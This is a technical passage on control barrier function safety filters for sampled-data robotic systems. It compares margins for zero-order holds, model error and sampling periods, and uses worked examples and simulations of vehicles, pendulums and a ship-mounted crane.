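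In *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, Chaubey and colleagues use the local second-derivative margin with a sampling period of 50 milliseconds. Computing the margin and solving the quadratic program together took a median of 2 to 9 milliseconds, depending on the system and the barrier function. They simulated 500 runs of a vehicle and 443 of a planar multirotor, each starting on a course that would have hit an obstacle of radius 0.1 m. The quadratic program had a solution at every sample, and h stayed positive at every simulation step, with five steps per hold.

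With the better of the two barrier functions, the vehicle passed the obstacle at a median distance of about one millimetre. The decay rate was 19.98 per second, just below the limit of 1/T = 20, so the filter intervened late and the strip was very thin. A designer with an exact model would want this, but on hardware a millimetre would not cover the error of an ordinary position sensor, so the designer would need to add a separate allowance for it.

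### Tests on a unicycle and a spacecraft

Breeden and colleagues compared the margins in two simulations with T = 0.1. In the first, a unicycle, a wheeled robot that cannot move sideways, had to get around an obstacle of radius 10 at speeds of up to 5 units per second. Its safety function is roughly the distance to the obstacle, with a correction for the heading. In the second, a spacecraft had to turn an instrument towards a target while keeping it at least 36 degrees away from a fixed object such as the sun.

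The table gives the global controller margins and, for the unicycle, the smallest physical margin that any choice of α allows.

| Margin | ν, unicycle | ν, spacecraft | Smallest δ, unicycle, T = 0.1 | The same, T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential Lipschitz | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 14.2 | above 10⁴⁰ | 420 |
| Linear Lipschitz | 570 | 2.9 | 0.54 | 0.054 |
| Largest drop among reachable states | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.053 |
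| Second derivative | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.013 | 0.00013 |

The value of 10⁵⁰ comes from a large Lipschitz constant in an exponent. Working backwards from the numbers gives l₂T of about 114. The physical margins follow the scaling derived above, so a period ten times shorter makes the strip ten times thinner for the linear Lipschitz margin and a hundred times thinner for the second-derivative margin. The value of 0.54 is close to the 0.5 units that the unicycle can cover in one hold.

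In the runs, the second-derivative method used γ = 1 and the other methods used α(h) = h. With α(h) = h, a margin of 570 forces h to rise until the unicycle is several hundred units from the obstacle. The unicycle therefore turned away from its target with the exponential margin and both versions of the linear margin, but it reached the target with the remaining margins. The spacecraft reached its target with all the local margins and with the global second-derivative margin. With the other global margins, the quadratic program eventually had no solution and the spacecraft drifted away from the target attitude.

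Breeden and colleagues then added a second obstacle that left a corridor 0.3 units wide. The unicycle passed through with either version of the second-derivative margin but stopped with the best alternative, the local version of the largest drop. A global strip of 0.53 on each side closes such a corridor completely, while 0.013 on each side leaves about nine-tenths of it open. Since 0.53 is the minimum over all choices of α, tuning the decay rate would not have let the unicycle through with the global version.

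How close a system comes to the edge of the safe set depends on the decay rate as well as the controller margin. For the spacecraft, the global second-derivative margin was larger than the local versions of the Lipschitz margin and of the largest drop. The spacecraft still came closer to the forbidden direction with the global margin, because that run used a decay rate of 10 per second instead of 1. These are single runs on exact dynamics, without noise or delay, so they illustrate the ranking of the margins but are weak evidence of how a real vehicle would perform.

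### Agents that command acceleration

The second-derivative proof assumes that the filter can influence dh/dt. For a higher relative degree, Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, apply the same idea to the last function in the high-order construction, ψ. For relative degree 2 and a linear α, ψ = dh/dt + λh. With the same λ at both levels, their condition is

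dψ/dt ≥ −(1 − e^(−λT))·ψ/T + ½TM

where M bounds the size of the second derivative of ψ. The factor 1 − e^(−λT), the γ equivalent to a decay rate of λ, is below 1 for every λ, so the designer doesn't have to check separately that λT ≤ 1. But M bounds curvature in both directions, so this margin also charges for curvature that would help.

They simulated a robot that had to pass a round obstacle of radius 1 and reach a target behind it within five seconds, with T = 0.1 s. Without a margin, the robot cut into the obstacle when its initial heading was straight at the obstacle or 15 degrees off. With the margin, the quadratic program became infeasible from every starting direction they report. The tightened safety constraint caused this when the robot headed towards the obstacle. At 30 and 90 degrees, the cause was the tightened deadline, which they also impose through a barrier function.

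Their remedy keeps the margin unchanged and relaxes the limit on how fast ψ may decay. The original condition keeps ψ at the end of a hold at or above e^(−λT) times its value at the start. The relaxed version multiplies this bound by a weight ω between 0 and 1, and the program penalizes moving ω away from 1. At ω = 0, which corresponds to γ = 1, ψ may fall to zero in one hold but not below it. With this change the robot reached the target safely from every tested direction. A slack variable on the whole inequality, like the one Cheng and colleagues use, would also have restored feasibility, but it can use up the margin and so remove the guarantee.

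### Checking the whole reachable set

A filter can impose the derivative condition at every state the system might reach before the next sample, instead of reducing the effect of the hold to one number. In *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, Singletary, Chen and Ames choose one action u that satisfies s(z, u) ≥ 0 for all reachable z. The constraints stay linear, with one inequality for each state. Breeden and colleagues took the idea for their largest-drop margin from this paper. Their single inequality implies all the separate ones, so it is simpler and at least as cautious.

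The reachable set has to cover every available action, not only the one the filter chooses. The path under the chosen action depends on u, so restricting the set to that path would be less cautious but would make the constraint nonlinear. In the disc, standing still passes the check only if every point within 0.1 m is also in the disc. An agent moving slowly outwards therefore stops 0.1 m from the edge, whatever the decay rate.

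Their safe set rests on a backup controller that can bring the system to a small region known to be safe. A state belongs to the set if the backup controller, with its actions held for the same period, brings the system from that state to the region without a violation. The filter therefore applies the backup action when no action passes the check for the whole reachable set, which can happen in safe states near the edge of the set.

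The filter handles state uncertainty in the same way. If the true state may differ from the estimate by a known set of errors, the filter adds that set to the reachable one. However, errors can grow along the backup trajectory, and tracking a growing set is slow and numerically delicate. Singletary and his co-authors avoid this by requiring incremental stability, which here means that two trajectories under the same inputs never move further apart in a suitable measure of distance. The filter can then simulate one nominal trajectory and carry the error set along unchanged. Their test system, a two-wheeled Segway, is not incrementally stable, so they first added a feedback term designed to make it so.

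A known input delay needs no margin if the model is exact. Suppose an action takes effect n periods after the filter chooses it. The filter stores the last n actions, simulates the system forward through them and applies its condition at the state predicted for when the new action takes effect. The stored actions are already fixed, so the constraint remains linear in the new one. The system must stay safe on its own until the first action takes effect, and the error set must cover any prediction error. If the delay is not a whole number of periods, the designer can round it and enlarge the error set to cover the difference.

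In the simulation, the Segway had to stay within half a metre of its starting point, and the controller received only noisy sensor data. The ordinary condition kept the Segway within this limit at 40 Hz but failed at 20 Hz, and also with a delay of 30 milliseconds. The robust condition kept it within the limit in these cases. To run faster, the filter imposed the condition only at the ten points of the backup trajectory nearest the boundary, whereas the proof requires it along the whole trajectory.

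### What the designer has to know

All these methods need a model of the dynamics and a limit on the available actions. The Lipschitz margins also need the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, L_g h and α(h), and the maximum speed of the state. The second-derivative margin needs η. The local versions and the method of Singletary et al. need a set guaranteed to contain every state reachable in one period.

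The action limit has to cover the filter's output as well as the agent's usual proposals. The filter computes ν before it chooses an action, and its corrections can be much larger than the agent's proposals, as in the chattering quadrotor model. In the disc, η grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the permitted speed quadruples the margin. A designer can reduce ν by narrowing the permitted range, provided the program enforces the narrower range and still has a solution.

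Breeden and colleagues also require the gradient of h to be Lipschitz, so it cannot jump, though they allow isolated points without a second derivative. The gradient does jump at the corners of a minimum of several functions or a neural network made of piecewise-linear units. Evaluating the second derivative on both sides of a corner does not account for the jump. If h is a minimum, the filter can impose a separate tightened condition on each function.

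If the designer's value η' is below the true bound η, the guarantee fails by a limited amount. Each hold can cost up to ½T²(η − η') more than the margin covers. As long as the filter still finds an action, h never falls below

−T²(η − η')/(2γ)

after a safe start. Suppose the designer of the disc filter assumed a top speed of 0.8 m/s, so that η' = 1.28, and the point actually moves at 1 m/s. With γ = 1 it can end up 2 mm outside the disc, and with γ = 0.1 almost 2 cm. The larger γ makes the strip thinner and also leads to a smaller violation, because outside the disc it forces h to recover faster.

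In practice, many margins are estimates. Shaw Cortez and colleagues replace their formula with a tuning parameter in the controller, and their theorem holds only if that parameter is at least as large as the formula's value. Chaubey and colleagues find η by a numerical search from several starting points, enlarge the result slightly, and state that it is not certified. Liu, Xiao and Belta approximate M from a few points in each hold and add a correction based on another Lipschitz constant. Such estimates can work well, especially for a Lipschitz margin. In the disc with a = 1, a designer could cut the linear margin to a quarter of its value before the point left the disc. But if a designer tunes ν until the violations stop, the tests support that value only for the speeds and states that occurred in them.

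A correct margin does not guarantee that a suitable action exists. Chaubey and colleagues prove safety only while the quadratic program has a solution. To guarantee a solution at every sample, the safe set would need a reserve of at least ν on its boundary, and adding that reserve shrinks the set. For sets with such a reserve, Breeden and colleagues derive a bound on T below which a solution always exists.

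No action can meet the tightened condition where L_g h vanishes on the boundary and h is momentarily constant. At the left end of the ellipse studied by Brunke and colleagues, where every action satisfied the original condition, the tightened one becomes 0 ≥ ν, which rules out even the gentle accelerations that would have kept the body inside. The filter then at least reports an infeasible program instead of passing an unsafe action, but the designer still needs a backup action or a safety function of relative degree 1.

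## Margins added to the predicted next value

A designer who keeps the exact one-step condition avoids the errors of linearising h but still needs a margin, because the condition limits h only at the end of the hold. The system can leave the safe set and return before then.

### Passing through an obstacle

A thin post of radius 0.04 m stands at the origin, and the agent is 0.045 m from its centre. The agent proposes to drive straight across at 1 m/s and holds this velocity for 0.1 s, ending 0.055 m beyond the centre. The distance to the post's surface, h = |q| − 0.04, is 0.005 at the first sample and 0.015 at the second. Because h has increased, the step meets the one-step condition for every γ, even though the agent passes through the centre of the post, where h = −0.04, after 0.045 s.

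An agent can jump across an obstacle like this whenever it covers more than the obstacle's width in one hold. A vehicle that moves at 10 m/s and chooses an action ten times a second can jump across anything less than a metre wide, including a pedestrian. It can't jump across wider obstacles, but it can still cut through their edges.

A filter that linearises h at the agent's current position prevents the agent from jumping across a round obstacle in one time step, because the half-plane of positions it allows excludes the obstacle's entire far side. The margins of Breeden and colleagues are used in filters of this kind. A filter can allow the jump if it searches the full, nonconvex set of actions, scores candidate actions by their end positions, or linearises h at the position the proposed action would lead to.

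For straight-line motion there is an exact remedy. Suppose the filter keeps every sample at least a distance R from the centre of the post, and let d be the smallest distance between the centre and the path from one sample to the next. If the closest point of the path is one of its ends, d is at least R. Otherwise the line from the centre to the closest point meets the path at a right angle and divides it into two pieces. Together they are at most vT long, where v is the top speed, so the shorter piece is at most vT/2. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

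d² ≥ R² − (vT/2)²

The path stays outside the post if the right-hand side is at least r², where r is the post's radius. The filter therefore has to treat the post as if its radius were

R = √(r² + (vT/2)²)

If an agent moves in a straight line at speed v and covers vT = 0.1 m in each time step T, a post of radius 0.04 m must be enlarged to a radius of R = √(0.04² + 0.05²) = 0.064 m, which is 2.4 cm more than its real radius. No smaller radius is enough, because an agent that starts and ends a step at distance R from the post's centre just touches the post halfway. An obstacle of radius 1 m needs to be enlarged by only 1.2 mm.

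A convex safe set, such as the earlier disc, needs no such margin if the motion is straight, because the set contains the whole segment between any two safe samples.

An agent that commands acceleration usually follows a curved path. If its acceleration never exceeds b, the path deviates from the straight segment between two consecutive samples by at most bT²/8. If the safe set is convex, keeping every sample at least that far inside its edge keeps the path between samples in the set too. With b = 10 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the margin is 1.25 cm. For a round obstacle, the designer can add bT²/8 to r before calculating R.

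### The zero-order condition

The enlarged radius depends on the obstacle being round. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, derive a margin that works for any shape and for nonlinear motion. If h depends only on the state and the permitted loss is a constant fraction γ, their condition is

h(x_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x_k) + β

Here x_(k+1) is the exact state at the end of the hold, and β is a positive constant, written δ in the paper. A function h is a zero-order CBF if some available action always meets this condition. "Zero-order" refers both to the zero-order hold and to the lack of derivatives of h in the condition.

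Their guarantee requires

β ≥ l_h·TΔ

where l_h is the largest length of the gradient of h, and Δ is again the top speed of the state, both taken over the safe set. The proof looks at one hold from its end:

1. If h(x_k) ≥ 0, the condition gives h(x_(k+1)) ≥ β, because γ is at most 1.
2. Inside the safe set, h changes at a rate of at most l_h·Δ. Going backwards from the end of the hold, h therefore takes at least β/(l_h·Δ) seconds to fall from β to zero.
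3. This time is at least T, so h is non-negative throughout the hold.
4. The next sample is safe, and the argument starts again.

The margin also speeds up the return to the safe set, as long as the filter can meet the condition outside it. A violation then shrinks by more than β per step instead of by a fixed fraction. With β = 0.1, a violation of 0.5 is gone within five steps.

### What the general margin costs

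For the post, h = |q| − r has a gradient of length 1 and the top speed is 1 m/s, so β must be at least 0.1 m, about four times the exact value of 0.024 m. The filter then requires every hold to end at least 14 cm from the centre of the post, although 6.4 cm would be enough.

The larger value also covers a harmless case, in which an agent starts on the post's surface, moves straight away from it at full speed, and ends the hold with h = 0.1. The proof uses only the value at the end of the hold, so it does not rule out paths where h was zero a full period earlier. If the samples at the start and end of the hold are both known to have h ≥ β, half the margin is sufficient, because every moment of the hold is within T/2 of one of them. The exact value is smaller still because it also takes into account that the path is straight and the post is round.

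| Margin on the distance | r = 4 cm, T = 0.1 s | r = 4 cm, T = 0.01 s | r = 1 m, T = 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order condition | 10 cm | 1 cm | 10 cm |
| Half of it, with both samples outside the margin | 5 cm | 0.5 cm | 5 cm |
| Exact value for straight paths | 2.4 cm | 0.03 cm | 0.12 cm |

The strip that the agent loses can be much wider than β. If h is below β/γ, the condition requires h to increase, so the physical margin is β/γ. The strip around the post is 10 cm wide with γ = 1, but 1 metre wide with γ = 0.1.

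A designer who wants a small γ can instead enlarge the obstacle by β, by applying the plain one-step condition to h − β. The strip is then β wide for every γ, and β can be half as large because both samples are outside the strip. The agent has to start outside the strip, but the zero-order condition also covers a start inside it if a suitable action exists. On the post's surface, the only such action is to move directly away at full speed.

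The choice of h also affects how far the agent must stay from the post. The function |q|² − r² describes the same post, but its gradient grows with distance. In a round room of radius 5 m, the gradient reaches a length of 10, which makes β equal to 1. Even with γ = 1, the agent has to stay at least 96 cm from the post's surface. A function that measures distance is a much better choice for this method because its gradient has length 1 everywhere.

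### Rules that involve the action

Some safety rules depend on the action as well as the state. A wheeled robot on a slope may tip over if it turns too sharply at speed. Tan and colleagues describe this with

h(x, u) = W/(2H) − tan φ(x) − |vω|/(9.81·cos φ(x))

where W is the robot's width, H is the height of its centre of mass, and φ is its roll angle, which depends on where it stands. The action consists of the forward speed v and the turning rate ω. An ordinary CBF cannot handle such a rule directly, because h depends on an action that may jump.

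At each sample the action changes from u_(k−1) to u_k, so h can jump as well. The zero-order condition compares the end of the coming hold with the value just before the jump:

h(x_(k+1), u_k) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x_k, u_(k−1)) + β

While u_k is held, h changes only when the state changes. The backwards argument therefore applies to the whole hold, including the moment right after the jump, and l_h only has to bound the gradient of h with respect to the state. For the robot on the slope, that gradient depends on how quickly the terrain's slope changes.

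At the first sample there is no previous action. The theorem requires only that some available action u' satisfies h(x_0, u') ≥ 0. The proof adds an imaginary interval of T seconds before the start, during which the system holds u'. The safety guarantee does not cover this interval, but it applies in full from t = 0 onwards. In software, the designer therefore has to initialise the "previous action" to one that is safe at the starting state, even if the actuators never apply it.

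### Two simulations

Tan and colleagues first tested the condition on a body that moves along a line. The controller sets the body's acceleration, up to 10 in either direction, every 0.1 s. The body starts at position 0 with a speed of 2 and must stay below position 10 or, in a second version, within √10 of the origin. The proposed action is always zero, so without a filter the body would cross the limit. The filter prevented this in both versions, as did a discrete-time high-order condition.

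The simulation used β = 0.01, far below the value the theorem requires, so the theorem does not cover this run. With speeds up to 2 and accelerations up to 10, the state can change at a rate of up to √104 ≈ 10.2, so β would have to be about 1.02. Even counting only the change in position, β would have to be 0.2. The run is also a weak test of the margin, because h is lowest at the end of each hold as long as the body keeps moving towards the limit.

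The plot's caption gives γ = 1, but the text requires a value below 1. With γ = 1 and the position limit at 10, the filter would brake gently once and then need a deceleration of 36, well beyond the actuator limit. The run probably used a smaller value. With γ = 0.1, for example, the deceleration would start at 2 and fall by a tenth per step, and the body would come to rest β/γ = 0.1 from the position limit.

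In the other simulation, a robot followed a path over uneven ground at speeds and turning rates that would have tipped it over, but the filter kept h non-negative. The filter predicted the next state by numerical integration and searched for the action with a nonlinear solver. The simulation took 4 seconds on a laptop. According to Tan and colleagues, a filter that simulated many candidate actions in parallel performed similarly.

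### When the model of the next state is approximate

Every condition on the predicted value requires the state at the next sample, and computing that state means solving the differential equation with the action held constant. If the action is a velocity, this takes one multiplication and one addition. But most nonlinear systems have no closed-form solution, so Taylor and colleagues build their condition on approximate models.

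The Euler method evaluates the dynamics once, at the current state:

F₁(x, u) = x + T·(f(x) + g(x)u)

The midpoint method first takes half a step and then uses the dynamics at the point it reaches:

z = x + (T/2)·(f(x) + g(x)u)

F₂(x, u) = x + T·(f(z) + g(z)u)

Both belong to the Runge-Kutta family, which combines evaluations of the dynamics at several intermediate points. Taylor and colleagues put such a model F into the condition

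h(F(x_k, u_k)) ≥ h(x_k) − T·α(h(x_k))

and call a function that some available action can always satisfy a sampled-data CBF, provided it meets some regularity requirements. They also require T·α(h) ≤ h inside the safe set. For α(h) = a·h, the condition is the one-step condition with γ = aT, and the requirement becomes aT ≤ 1.

Tan and colleagues show that the action appears in the predicted h only if the order of the integration method is at least the relative degree. If the agent commands acceleration and h depends on position, the Euler method is therefore not enough, but the midpoint method is. Taylor and colleagues prove that the midpoint method also keeps the prediction affine in the action for this kind of system, so a concave h still gives a convex constraint. Higher-order methods predict the position more accurately but can make the prediction nonlinear in the action.

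### Consistency

A short period only helps if the model's error shrinks fast enough. Taylor and colleagues call a model one-step consistent if, for all short periods, its error over one step satisfies

|exact next state − predicted next state| ≤ T·ρ(T)

where ρ(T) goes to zero with T. The error per step has to shrink faster than T because a shorter period means more steps. In one second there are 1/T steps, and their errors add up to at most ρ(T).

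Suppose a wheeled robot drives at 1 m/s and turns at 2 radians per second, with a time step of T = 0.1 s. The Euler method predicts a straight step, but the robot follows an arc and ends up about 1 cm from the predicted position. At T = 0.05 s, the error is about a quarter of that. With the midpoint method, the error at T = 0.1 s is 0.17 mm.

Taylor and colleagues prove that every Runge-Kutta model is one-step consistent on a closed and bounded set if the functions f and g are locally Lipschitz and the controller's actions stay below one fixed bound for all short periods.

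The bound on the actions can fail if the agent commands acceleration. The midpoint method predicts the position of the vehicle at the wall exactly, but the braking that vehicle needs grew tenfold when the period was ten times shorter. So without actuator limits, no fixed bound on the actions exists unless the designer excludes states like this one or adds a velocity term to h.

### How far outside the system can go

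The main theorem of Taylor and colleagues states that a controller that satisfies the condition on a consistent model makes the real system practically safe, so a short enough period keeps its samples within any chosen distance of the safe set. The proof considers a thin strip around the safe set and distinguishes three positions of the current state:

- **Inside the safe set:** the predicted next state is also in the set, and for a short enough period the model's error is smaller than the width of the strip.
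- **Just outside:** the condition does not let the predicted h fall, so the error can use up only the part of the strip that is left.
- **Near the outer edge of the strip:** the condition raises the predicted h by an amount proportional to T. The error is at most proportional to T·ρ(T), which is smaller for short periods, so the real system moves back towards the safe set.

The theorem does not give the length of the period, but for a linear α one can work out the size of the violation directly. The real and the predicted h differ by at most l_h·Tρ(T), so

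h(x_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − aT)·h(x_k) − l_h·Tρ(T)

After a safe start, h at the samples therefore never falls below

−l_h·ρ(T)/a

For smooth dynamics, this violation is proportional to T with the Euler method and to T² with the midpoint method. If h is a distance and a = 1 per second, the turning robot can be at most 10 cm outside the safe set with the Euler method and 1.7 mm with the midpoint method. With a = 10 per second, these values are ten times smaller.

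A model learned from data may not be consistent. If the learned f is wrong by a fixed amount e, the error per step is about T·e, so ρ(T) does not go below e. The violation can then reach l_h·e/a however short the period is. The designer needs a better model or a margin that covers e.

The theorem does not cover the time between samples, when a state with top speed v can be up to vT/2 further out. This extra distance also shrinks with T, but it remains even with a perfect model.

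### Pendulums at two to a hundred decisions per second

Taylor and colleagues tested their filter on simulated inverted pendulums with a motor at every joint and no torque limit. The single pendulum had three safe sets: an ellipse in angle and speed, angles within 1 radian of upright, and angles above −0.1 radians. The double pendulum had to keep the sum of its squared angles below 1. They used the Euler method for the ellipse and the midpoint method for the other sets, with a = 1 per second throughout.

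The experiments used 11 sampling periods for each system, from 0.05 to 0.5 s for the single pendulum and from 0.01 to 0.1 s for the double pendulum. Every setting was simulated from at least 500 starting states, and each run lasted 10 seconds. The largest distance from the safe set in any run at a given setting decreased once the sampling period was short enough, as the theorem predicts.

Some starting states in the simulations of the angle limits show why being safe at each sample may not be enough. In one, a single pendulum starts at an angle of 1 radian, on the edge of its safe set, and moves outwards at 5 radians per second. The condition requires it to be back at 1 radian or less by the next sample. If gravity is neglected, a constant torque that just achieves this lets the pendulum swing a further 5T/4 radians outwards, where T is the sampling period. This is 0.06 radians at T = 0.05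 s and 0.6 radians at T = 0.5 s. At the next sample, the pendulum passes the edge again, moving inwards at 5 radians per second. The torque has to produce an angular acceleration of 200 radians per second squared at T = 0.05 s, and halving the period doubles this figure. The bound on the actions therefore fails for some of the starting states in these simulations.

### One margin for the hold and the model error

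A filter can cover the model error in the same way as the hold. Tan and colleagues suppose that the predicted h differs from the true one by at most m(T, u) and require

(predicted h) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x_k) + β + m(T, u)

This condition implies the exact zero-order condition, so it guarantees safety at all times. With a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, m is proportional to T⁵. Halving the period divides m by 32 but only halves β, so for short periods the hold requires the larger margin. The constant in front of T⁵ depends on the dynamics, and the designer must bound it.

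*Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* uses a single margin to account for the hold, model error and outside disturbances. The margin must be at least the largest amount by which the predicted h at the end of the hold can exceed the lowest real h during it, over all available actions and permitted disturbances. Subtracting the margin from the prediction gives a lower bound on the real h throughout the hold. The proof establishes this only at the sample times, but the same inequality also applies between them.

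This definition can use the current state, so it may be less cautious than one constant for the whole safe set. For the agent near the post, however, the margin is still 0.1 m, because the agent can always move directly away at full speed, which raises h by 0.1 m during the hold.

On the crane, the researchers calculated the margin only for the action the controller had applied in the previous period. They sampled states from a ball around the measured one and checked h at a finite number of times during the hold. This makes the margin smaller and quick to compute, but the new action may differ from the previous one, so the result is an estimate. The published formula appears to contain a sign error. It minimises the margin subject only to upper limits, which would give zero whenever a solution exists, but the definition requires a lower limit.

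The researchers describe their hardware test as the first for a zero-order CBF. A crane with a boom about 2.4 m long had to lower a pipe 4 cm in diameter into a tube with a 5 cm opening, while a moving platform shifted the crane's base 5 cm to either side once per second. A predictive controller that required only h ≥ 0 violated the constraint, but the same controller with the robust zero-order condition did not. The researchers did not test the one-step condition without a margin, so the improvement may come partly from the barrier condition rather than the margin.

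## Choosing the step size and the moments of decision

A margin helps only if some available action meets the tightened condition. The margin grows with the sampling period T, so a long period can require more than the actuators can deliver. A short period may leave too little time to compute an action. Some methods use the state to determine when the next decision is due, instead of fixing the period.

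### Periods for which the filter has a solution

Breeden and colleagues derive a period that is short enough for their second-derivative margin. They assume that every state in the safe set has an available action with

dh/dt ≥ −Γ·h(x) + m

where Γ and m are positive constants. On the boundary this action makes h rise at a rate of at least m, so m measures the actuators' reserve there. Γ determines how quickly the requirement loosens towards the interior. A third constant, M, is the global value of the curvature bound η, which covers the whole safe set and all available actions.

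With the global margin ½TM, the filter requires dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)·h + ½TM. The assumed action meets this requirement if

(γ/T − Γ)·h + (m − ½TM) ≥ 0

Since h is never negative in the safe set, it is enough that neither bracket is negative, which gives

T ≤ min(γ/Γ, 2m/M)

The first limit keeps the filter's decay rate γ/T at or above Γ, and the second keeps the margin within the reserve m. The second limit does not apply if the curvature is never harmful, as in front of a flat wall.

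In the disc, h rises fastest when the point moves towards the centre at 1 m/s, so its maximum rate of increase is 2|q|. The values Γ = 2 and m = 2 satisfy the assumption, and the curvature gives M = 2. With γ = 1, the bound is T ≤ min(0.5, 2) = 0.5 s, so the filter always has a solution at the 0.1 s time step used so far.

The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so a longer period can be safe. Γ = 1 and m = 1 also satisfy the assumption, and they allow T ≤ 1 s for the same disc and filter. Above 1 s, the filter has no solution at the centre, because it requires dh/dt to be positive there and dh/dt is zero for every velocity. The point could safely stand still at the centre for any length of time, but the filter rejects this because its margin assumes full speed, which would carry the point from the centre past the edge in a hold of more than 1 s.

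For a top speed v and a general γ, the best choice of constants gives a period T ≤ √γ/v. Doubling the top speed halves the longest allowed period, because the reserve grows with the speed but the curvature grows with the square of the speed. More powerful actuators can therefore make a fixed period too long, unless the designer caps the actions.

No period helps if m cannot be positive, as at the left end of the ellipse that Brunke and colleagues studied.

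A better margin can also greatly reduce computation. In Breeden and colleagues' unicycle test, the largest-drop margin would need about 400 decisions per second to match the thin strip that the second-derivative margin achieves with ten. For the spacecraft, it would need about 600.

### Treating the hold as a disturbance

In *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, Bahati, Ong and Ames start from a controller k(x) that is safe in continuous time and ask how much damage the hold can do. The difference e = x_k − x(t) between the sampled and the current state acts as a disturbance. If k changes by at most L_k per unit of state and |L_g h| is at most λ, then

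dh/dt ≥ −α(h) − L_k·λ·|e|

A state that moves at a speed of at most B changes by no more than BT during the hold. With α(h) = a·h, the system then stays in the enlarged set where h ≥ −d, with

d = L_k·λ·B·T/a

The constants λ and B must also be valid in the enlarged set. At its edge, the term −a·h equals a·d, which is just enough to cancel the disturbance.

The example of the point in front of a flat wall shows how cautious this is. If the point approaches at speed a·h, then L_k = a and λ = 1. With a top speed of v, d = vT, which is 10 cm for v = 1 m/s and T = 0.1 s. The point actually overshot by 3.3 cm when a = 15 per second, and it did not overshoot when aT ≤ 1.

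To keep the original safe set, Bahati and colleagues add a push in the direction that raises h:

k(x) + (1/ε)·(L_g h(x))ᵀ

A smaller ε gives a stronger push. The push is itself subject to the hold, so its direction can be slightly out of date. Let μ be the smallest value of |L_g h| near the boundary, G the Lipschitz constant of L_g h, and B the top speed with the push included. The safe set is forward invariant if

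T < μ / (B·(ε·L_k + G))

or, in terms of frequency, if the controller makes more than B·(ε·L_k + G)/μ decisions per second. At the wall, μ = 1 and G = 0, so the push has to exceed a·v·T. For a = 1 per second, v = 1 m/s and T = 0.1 s, this is 0.1 m/s, and it stops the point at least 10 cm from the wall. A Lipschitz margin costs the same full step at top speed, although the wall needs no margin at this decay rate.

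The assumption about L_k is awkward for learning agents because L_k describes the complete controller, including the agent's policy. If a policy changes its commanded velocity by 1 m/s over one centimetre, L_k is 100 per second, and at T = 0.1 s the push would have to exceed 10 m/s. The margins of Breeden and colleagues avoid this problem because they depend on the limits of the actions, not on how sharply the policy changes them.

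The proof also requires |L_g h| to stay above zero on the whole boundary. When the agent commands a body's acceleration, a single smooth h on a closed and bounded set cannot meet this requirement, because Brunke and colleagues showed that every level set contains an inactive state, where L_g h = 0.

Bahati and colleagues tested the push in the cruise-control simulation where the held controller had violated the constraint at every frequency. In it, a 1,650 kg car follows another travelling at 13.89 m/s. With the push at ε = 2.5, the controller still violated the constraint at low frequencies but not at high ones. The test was on a very small scale, with a push that works out at 0.012 newtons and plots that show h only within about 0.002 m of zero. By comparison, their rule requires a gap of about 347 m at the lead car's speed.

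They acknowledge that the constants are hard to obtain and the bound on T is conservative, and they describe the choice of the periodic controller's frequency as heuristic.

### Deciding when the condition is about to fail

An event-triggered controller keeps its action until a measured quantity reaches a threshold. Bahati and colleagues monitor

dh/dt + (1 + c)·α(h)

for the current state and the held action, where c is a positive constant. When this falls to zero, the controller chooses a new action. The new action meets the stricter condition with α, so the factor 1 + c leaves some room before the next event, and the push provides room at the boundary, where α(h) is zero.

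They prove that a minimum time separates any two events. Without such a result, the controller might have to make infinitely many decisions in a finite time, which control engineers call Zeno behaviour. The proof relies on a second limit on the period,

T < c·α(h_min) / (λ·B·(L_k + G/ε))

where h_min is the smallest value of h away from the boundary. The published formula leaves out B, although the preceding line of the proof requires it. To run the controller, however, the designer needs none of these constants.

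The wall example does not need the push. Let a = 1 per second and c = 1, and let the agent approach as fast as the filter permits. From 1 m away it moves at 1 m/s, and the trigger fires half a second later, at 0.5 m. It then moves at 0.5 m/s until it is 0.25 m away, which takes another half second. In general, the time between decisions is c/((1 + c)·a), and when the trigger fires, the agent would reach the wall in 1/((1 + c)·a) seconds at its current speed. The two times add up to 1/a, so a larger c makes decisions less frequent but leaves less time to react.

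That reaction time matters because a digital computer checks the trigger only at intervals. In this example, the interval between checks plus the time to compute a new action must be less than half a second. For other systems, the designer again needs a margin, calculated with the checking interval plus the computing time in place of T. Event triggering therefore runs the policy and the filter less often, but the sensors still have to be fast.

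### Computing the next decision time in advance

A self-triggered controller works out how long an action will stay safe at the moment it chooses the action, so it does not have to monitor the system in between. In 2019, Yang, Belta and Tron, in *Self-triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems Using Control Barrier Functions*, proposed the following loop:

1. Solve the quadratic program for the action u_k.
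2. Bound the distance the state can move in t seconds by (|f(x_k) + g(x_k)u_k|/L)·(e^(Lt) − 1), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics.
3. Use this distance to bound from below the amount by which the action clears the barrier condition. The time at which the bound reaches zero is the safe period.
4. Hold the action for the safe period, or for less if the system might stop making progress towards its target sooner.

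With several barrier conditions, the shortest safe period counts.

The controller computes a safe period for the action it has already chosen, whereas a fixed margin has to cover every available action. The advantage is that the controller can hold a gentle action for a long time.

But when the filter intervenes, the safe period can be zero, because the nearest safe action usually meets the condition with equality and so leaves no margin. Yang and colleagues prove that the period for progress towards the target does not shrink to zero, but they do not prove the same for the safe period.

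Adding a margin ν to the quadratic program provides the missing time. At the wall, an action that satisfies the condition with margin ν remains valid for ν/(a·w) seconds, where w is the speed of approach. With ν = 0.1 and a = 1, this is 0.1 s at 1 m/s and 0.5 s at 0.2 m/s. This reverses the Lipschitz margin calculation by fixing the margin and solving for the time.

In their test, the controller set the acceleration of a simulated body that had to move along a line from position 6 to −7 without going beyond −10. The body crossed this limit with a fixed update period of 0.75 s but not with self-triggered updates, which became more frequent near the limit. The interval between self-triggered updates settled at about 0.32 s near the target.

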